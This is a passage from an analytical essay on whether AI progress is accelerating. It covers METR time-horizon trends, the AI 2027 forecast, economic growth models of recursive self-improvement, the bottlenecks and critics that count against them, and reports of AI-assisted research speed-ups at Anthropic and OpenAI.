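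It also agrees closely with METR's trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year implies a doubling time of seven and a half months, and 15 points a year implies four months. These are close to METR's figures for the years up to early 2025 and the estimates from 2026, respectively. The agreement is partly built in, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

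As with chess ratings, steady growth in the index can count as linear or exponential progress, because its points have no natural size. Even the speed-up in 2024 depends on the scale. If Epoch had assigned nearly twice as many points to the gains below the April 2024 level, the graph would be a straight line.

A single score also averages abilities that improve at different rates. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led with 167.

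Other measures show different growth rates and curve shapes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what they can do without it. Their time horizon without written reasoning is only about three minutes, and it has doubled about once a year since 2019. *WeirdML Time Horizons* fits a single curve to results on machine-learning problems from June 2023 to February 2026, which is weak evidence against a break in the trend in 2024. But that analysis used language models' estimates of how long the problems would take people, with no measured times to check them against.

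OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict unseen text after initial training, before developers teach them to follow instructions or solve problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although they came out almost three years apart. Scores then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. That would explain a single speed-up around 2024, when companies began to release such models. Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the scores comes from how OpenAI measured them, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

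### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence for continuing acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's own version of the ECI and included models it had not released. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Public models alone are consistent with a jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out.

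The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the speed-up. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the cause. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's finding about compute and the economists' finding can both be right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

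Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The conclusion also rests on only one year of one company's index. But if the result holds up, it would be the second speed-up in about two years, and a single switch to a faster rate would no longer describe the data.

### The AI 2027 curve

The most influential forecast of superexponential AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One version of the forecast behind it assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that the longer the tasks an AI system can already do, the fewer new skills it needs to do even longer ones. Going from one minute to two hours takes planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, but a system that can work for a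 year may need little more to work for two. They also argued that a system able to do any task a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon.

This second argument is sound, but it applies to the measure and not necessarily to ability, since a machine of limited ability could have an infinite horizon. It gives a reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show when that will happen or why the reduction should be 10%.

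In a June 2025 critique of this forecast, titotal pointed out that the date when such a curve reaches infinity does not depend on its starting level. With METR's doubling times of 89 to 196 days, the horizon would become infinite in about two and a half to five and a half years, whether today's models can work for a minute or a week. The forecasters corrected some errors but kept the possibility of superexponential growth. In early 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025 and judged that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

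The superexponential forecast's graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. After GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a commenter on LessWrong called the result strong evidence against the superexponential model and could not see how any model would be eight times better by December. None was, but according to Naam, Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. That was a few months later than forecast, but sooner than the commenter had expected.

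The AI 2027 forecast has done worse since then. It predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most capable available models could do tasks that take people 30–40 hours, about one working week. That is a large advance since GPT-4, but closer to a steady exponential than to the AI 2027 curve.

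### Why test scores seem to explode

AI scores on some tests have risen from almost zero to almost full marks in months. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The best score was 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that its competitors cannot use, and 62.7% with the test's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to the 98% reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

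Steady improvement can produce such jumps. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 of solving each problem, and 98% means odds of 49 to 1. The odds rose about 930-fold in 14 months, which means they doubled roughly every six weeks. If they had doubled at a constant pace, the score would have risen slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveled off near 100%. This is only a rough illustration, because Epoch AI corrected and shortened the list of problems between the two scores.

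A test also measures progress only within a limited range. Models can improve for years before solving any problems on a hard test, and can keep improving after solving them all. Once a test is saturated, it no longer shows how fast models are improving. The ARC-AGI-3 organisers also say that its closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

### Test tasks and real work

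Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for his optimism about solar power, thinks the famous charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to AI. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The curve from AI 2027 was more than 100 times too high.

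Part of this gap was predictable because the people METR timed were new to each project. Naam accepts that an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- to fourfold gap. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

Naam further argues that real-world progress is much slower than the charts predict, but the measured pace depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and at 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Curves of METR's type through the middle of these ranges give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months.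 On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16.

These rough calculations, based on two figures for each month, suggest that the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, though researchers may have given them harder work as the year went on. Naam's conclusion holds for work that a company wants to hand over without checking, but a researcher who can try several times and keep the best result has seen progress almost as fast as METR's trend. OpenAI's results also varied by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

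In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam against a critic who points out that METR's horizons, the ECI and other measures all show rapid exponential growth. These measures do agree, but they all rely heavily on tasks with clear instructions and definite answers, so they could all overstate progress in the same way. The economist Noah Smith published Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Smith is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to be superhuman in most respects soon either way.

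The time horizon's link to the economy is weaker still. METR's 50% time horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, with no comparable change in American productivity. Even allowing for slow adoption, nobody can say how much economic output a doubling of the horizon would add.

### The compute and money behind the trend

Developers' resources grew throughout these trends, so none of them shows what would happen with constant resources. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, faster than Aschenbrenner's estimate of threefold. At 4.5-fold, compute doubles every five and a half months. The time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024, more slowly than compute, and has doubled faster since then. Better methods must account for much of the change.

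Using the models also costs more. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Naam argued in September that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, much as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. METR's later finding about Anthropic weakens his claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't weaken his argument about resources, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

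Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and by the spring they planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach a tenth of the world's present output in about five years. Its growth will almost certainly have to slow before then, and AI progress will slow too unless better methods make up the difference.

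## Could AI that improves AI bring about a singularity?

AI systems already help build their successors, so the loop that I. J. Good described exists in some form. It leads to a singularity only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but it can also run for decades while progress slows. Economists have a simple condition that separates the two outcomes, and estimates for AI research fall on both sides of it.

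### The condition for acceleration

Growth economists often describe research with the equation A′ = R^a A^b, where A is the level of technology, A′ is its rate of increase and R is the research effort. The exponent a measures how strongly progress depends on effort. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Better tools raise b, and a shortage of easy ideas lowers it.

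When people do the research, research effort R depends on how many of them a company can hire. When AI does the research, better AI increases R. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes A′ = A^(a+b), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−a−b) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get quicker only if a + b exceeds 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

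| a + b | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | exponential |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | fifth power of time |

At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. At 0.8, each takes about 15% longer, and growth eventually becomes slower than any exponential. Even then, a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years, so a feedback loop too weak to cause a singularity could still change a great deal.

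In another Princeton CITP post, Ed Felten considered a much weaker feedback loop, in which intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm and so grows barely faster than linearly. He finds it very plausible that designing machines has the same kind of diminishing returns as chess, and thinks believers in a singularity have to show otherwise. This is a fair answer to Good's certainty that an explosion would follow, but it doesn't establish which exponents apply to AI.

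The equation also assumes that better AI starts helping at once. In practice, a company has to train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite unless this time rapidly approaches zero. In the table's fastest case, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If a new generation of AI still took six months by then, progress would be slower than the equation predicts, though it could still be faster than exponential.

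### Is the loop strong enough in software?

Most estimates concern software, because companies can improve it without building new chip factories. In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought ask how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, a number they call r. In the equation above, r equals a/(1 − b) as long as b is below 1, so r is above 1 exactly when a + b is above 1.

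Computer chips show why a high r is not enough to cause an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of roughly 5 even though chip research became less productive throughout, so falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. Chips never had one because a chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many engineers.

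For software, Eth and Davidson drew on estimates by Epoch AI, which had studied fields with usable records. It estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The margins of error are wide because nobody recorded how much work went into most of this software. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If research effort also doubled every eight months, r would be 1, and if it doubled once a year, r would be 1.5. Researchers would need to know both rates accurately to say whether r exceeds 1.

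In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, r has a 58% chance of being above 1. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures mostly reflect uncertainty rather than measurement. AI researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gave a similarly wide range, saying they thought automation could make progress two to 20 times faster.

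In 2026 Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists published "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", which breaks the loop of AI improving AI into separate effects. The least certain is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, and so could not rule out a long and rapid one. They call their parameter estimates very loose and ask AI companies to release more data.

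Naam reaches a firmer conclusion, estimating that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 means that each improvement leads to another of the same size, his estimate puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2. One improvement would then produce 1.1 to 1.25 improvements in total, counting the first, which is useful but far from an explosion. Naam says that he could be wrong. His estimate also describes the loop in September 2026, when people still directed most of the research, and the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of that work.

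### Experiments, slow tasks and the physical world

Even brilliant AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. In "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to see how easily researchers can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and researchers and computing power are equally important at first, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double the pace of research.

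Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which favours an explosion. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, they got about zero, which would prevent an explosion unless computing power also grew. Their data cover too few companies to show which estimate is right. The answer depends partly on whether researchers can learn about large AI models from experiments on small ones. AI that chose its experiments better could also get more from the same computers.

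Computing power is growing anyway. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster.

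The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described a more general limit. If research requires many tasks, and no task can fully replace another, the slowest tasks determine the pace. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research becomes ten times faster and then stops speeding up, however clever the AI gets. Believers can reply that companies will have a strong incentive to automate the last 10%, and that ten years of progress in one year would be extraordinary anyway. The limit disappears only if AI can eventually do every essential task, including those that depend on slow physical processes.

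Luuk (2026) simulates this last problem in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his model, a more intelligent researcher chooses better ideas to test but can't make the tests run faster. If an ordinary researcher spots the best idea 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random, a researcher who always spots it is at most ten times faster. That researcher needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones.

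Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. He also accepts that the limit mostly does not apply to digital work. Because AI research is mostly digital, his argument is a better reason to doubt that superintelligence could invent new drugs or materials overnight than to doubt that AI could quickly improve its own software. People can also slow digital work by requiring permission for certain steps. In the simulation, such a rule cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

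### Walsh's and Thorstad's objections

Some critics think the idea of runaway intelligence is mistaken. In "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), arguing that believers had not supported their assumptions about growth.

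One of Walsh's best arguments is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how you do it. A person can get better at chess by practising, but learning how to learn is much harder. Walsh noted that deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. That was true in 2016, but AI systems now write much of the code for their successors and help run the experiments, so people are no longer the only ones improving AI. Walsh's distinction may still apply to the most original ideas in AI research, where people remain in charge.

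Walsh also argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. The reply is that a system that can already do useful research would get more done if it ran faster or if a company made thousands of copies of it. Good's argument depends on the first such system existing, which faster chips alone cannot guarantee.

Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, because it is only one level on a long scale that starts with insects. But human researchers currently do the work that improves AI, so AI that matched them would matter even if human intelligence were nothing special. In the growth model, the change comes gradually as AI takes over that work, without requiring a tipping point at exactly the human level.

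Both critics emphasise diminishing returns and physical limits. Walsh argues that gains might shrink with each generation of machines, and Thorstad cites evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. These arguments show that an explosion is not inevitable, but a believer can accept diminishing returns and still expect acceleration if r is above 1. Limits on intelligence must exist, but as Walsh says, we have no reason to think that people are close to them. He adds that some problems can't be solved by any computer, even a superintelligent one, but people can't solve them either, so machines could still far surpass people.

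Thorstad's most damaging objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the technology behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in areas such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly. Believers can correctly reply that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the growth model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A. If effort rises only with the square root of A, the condition for an explosion becomes a/2 + b above 1. With a and b both at 0.6, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and growth slows instead of exploding. Cunningham and his colleagues found the relationship between A and research effort the hardest to estimate.

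Like Williams, Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. Believers can point to past accelerations in economic growth, but the last one ended half a century ago, so history is a better reason to keep an open mind than to take either side.

### What AI companies report about themselves

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers somewhat to AI that designs its successor on its own. Cunningham and Whitfill found so many definitions that they stopped using the phrase as a technical term. The companies' figures clearly show that AI is helping, but they are much weaker evidence of how much faster progress has become.

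Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from writing all their code by hand, to using chatbots for short pieces of code, to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the report stated that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure the quantity of code rather than progress.

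In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. The second date is less reliable because the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest.

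OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. These figures, which also come from the company, show that researchers find agents useful enough to run constantly, but they don't measure the results of the research.

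The least reliable figures come from asking staff how much AI helps them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way its questions were framed. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging its effect on their work.

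Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, it would not make a company progress 12 times as fast. If it applied to 55% of the work and the rest went no faster, all the work together would take about half as long as before. Bottlenecks like this would explain why employees' impressions of progress are so much more dramatic than the company's measured progress.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most independent evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Based on all the evidence, METR thought the true increase could be as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

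According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. On a simple reading, without its AI the company would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that these could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic's redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help other companies go faster too.

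METR warned that it might be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make recent progress look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

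A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop is above its threshold. If AI suddenly takes over half of a company's research, progress speeds up even when a + b is below 1. The pace then falls back as ideas get harder to find, unless people keep adding staff, computers or new kinds of automation. To show that the loop can sustain itself, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising because the AI was getting better, while those other inputs stayed roughly constant. One year of data from a fast-growing company can't show this. METR was also told that most of the acceleration still came from people using AI as an assistant, and much less from AI working alone.

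The result still counts against the most confident sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength implies a gain of 10–25%, if his figure means what it appears to. METR's central estimate is well above both figures, although the bottom of its range is not.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal test for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article that credits a bot as co-author, the test requires that the company be making two years of normal progress in one, that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and that the trend seem likely to bring even more acceleration. The last requirement makes the test closer to Good's idea than a simple count of AI-written code would be.

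Anthropic's answer changed within three months. In August, it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Its share prospectus of 2 November still stated that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold.

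On 10 November, the company amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It did not name those models or publish its forecasts, so outsiders can't check the forecasts. Acting on a forecast is sensible for a safety policy because a company that waits for proof may respond too late, but the company's decision is weaker evidence of an acceleration than a measurement would be.

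### Would it matter without an explosion?

Noah Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He thinks AI is improving so fast that it will "look godlike" by 2040 whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

The growth model supports part of his argument, because a loop below the threshold can still produce enormous gains within a few decades. But without an explosion, progress depends more on companies continuing to increase their spending on chips and research, which they can't do at the present rate for long. Smith also leaves out the value of the extra time. If AI becomes vastly more capable than people by 2040 instead of 2027, governments have 13 more years to write laws, researchers to learn how to control it, and workers to change jobs.
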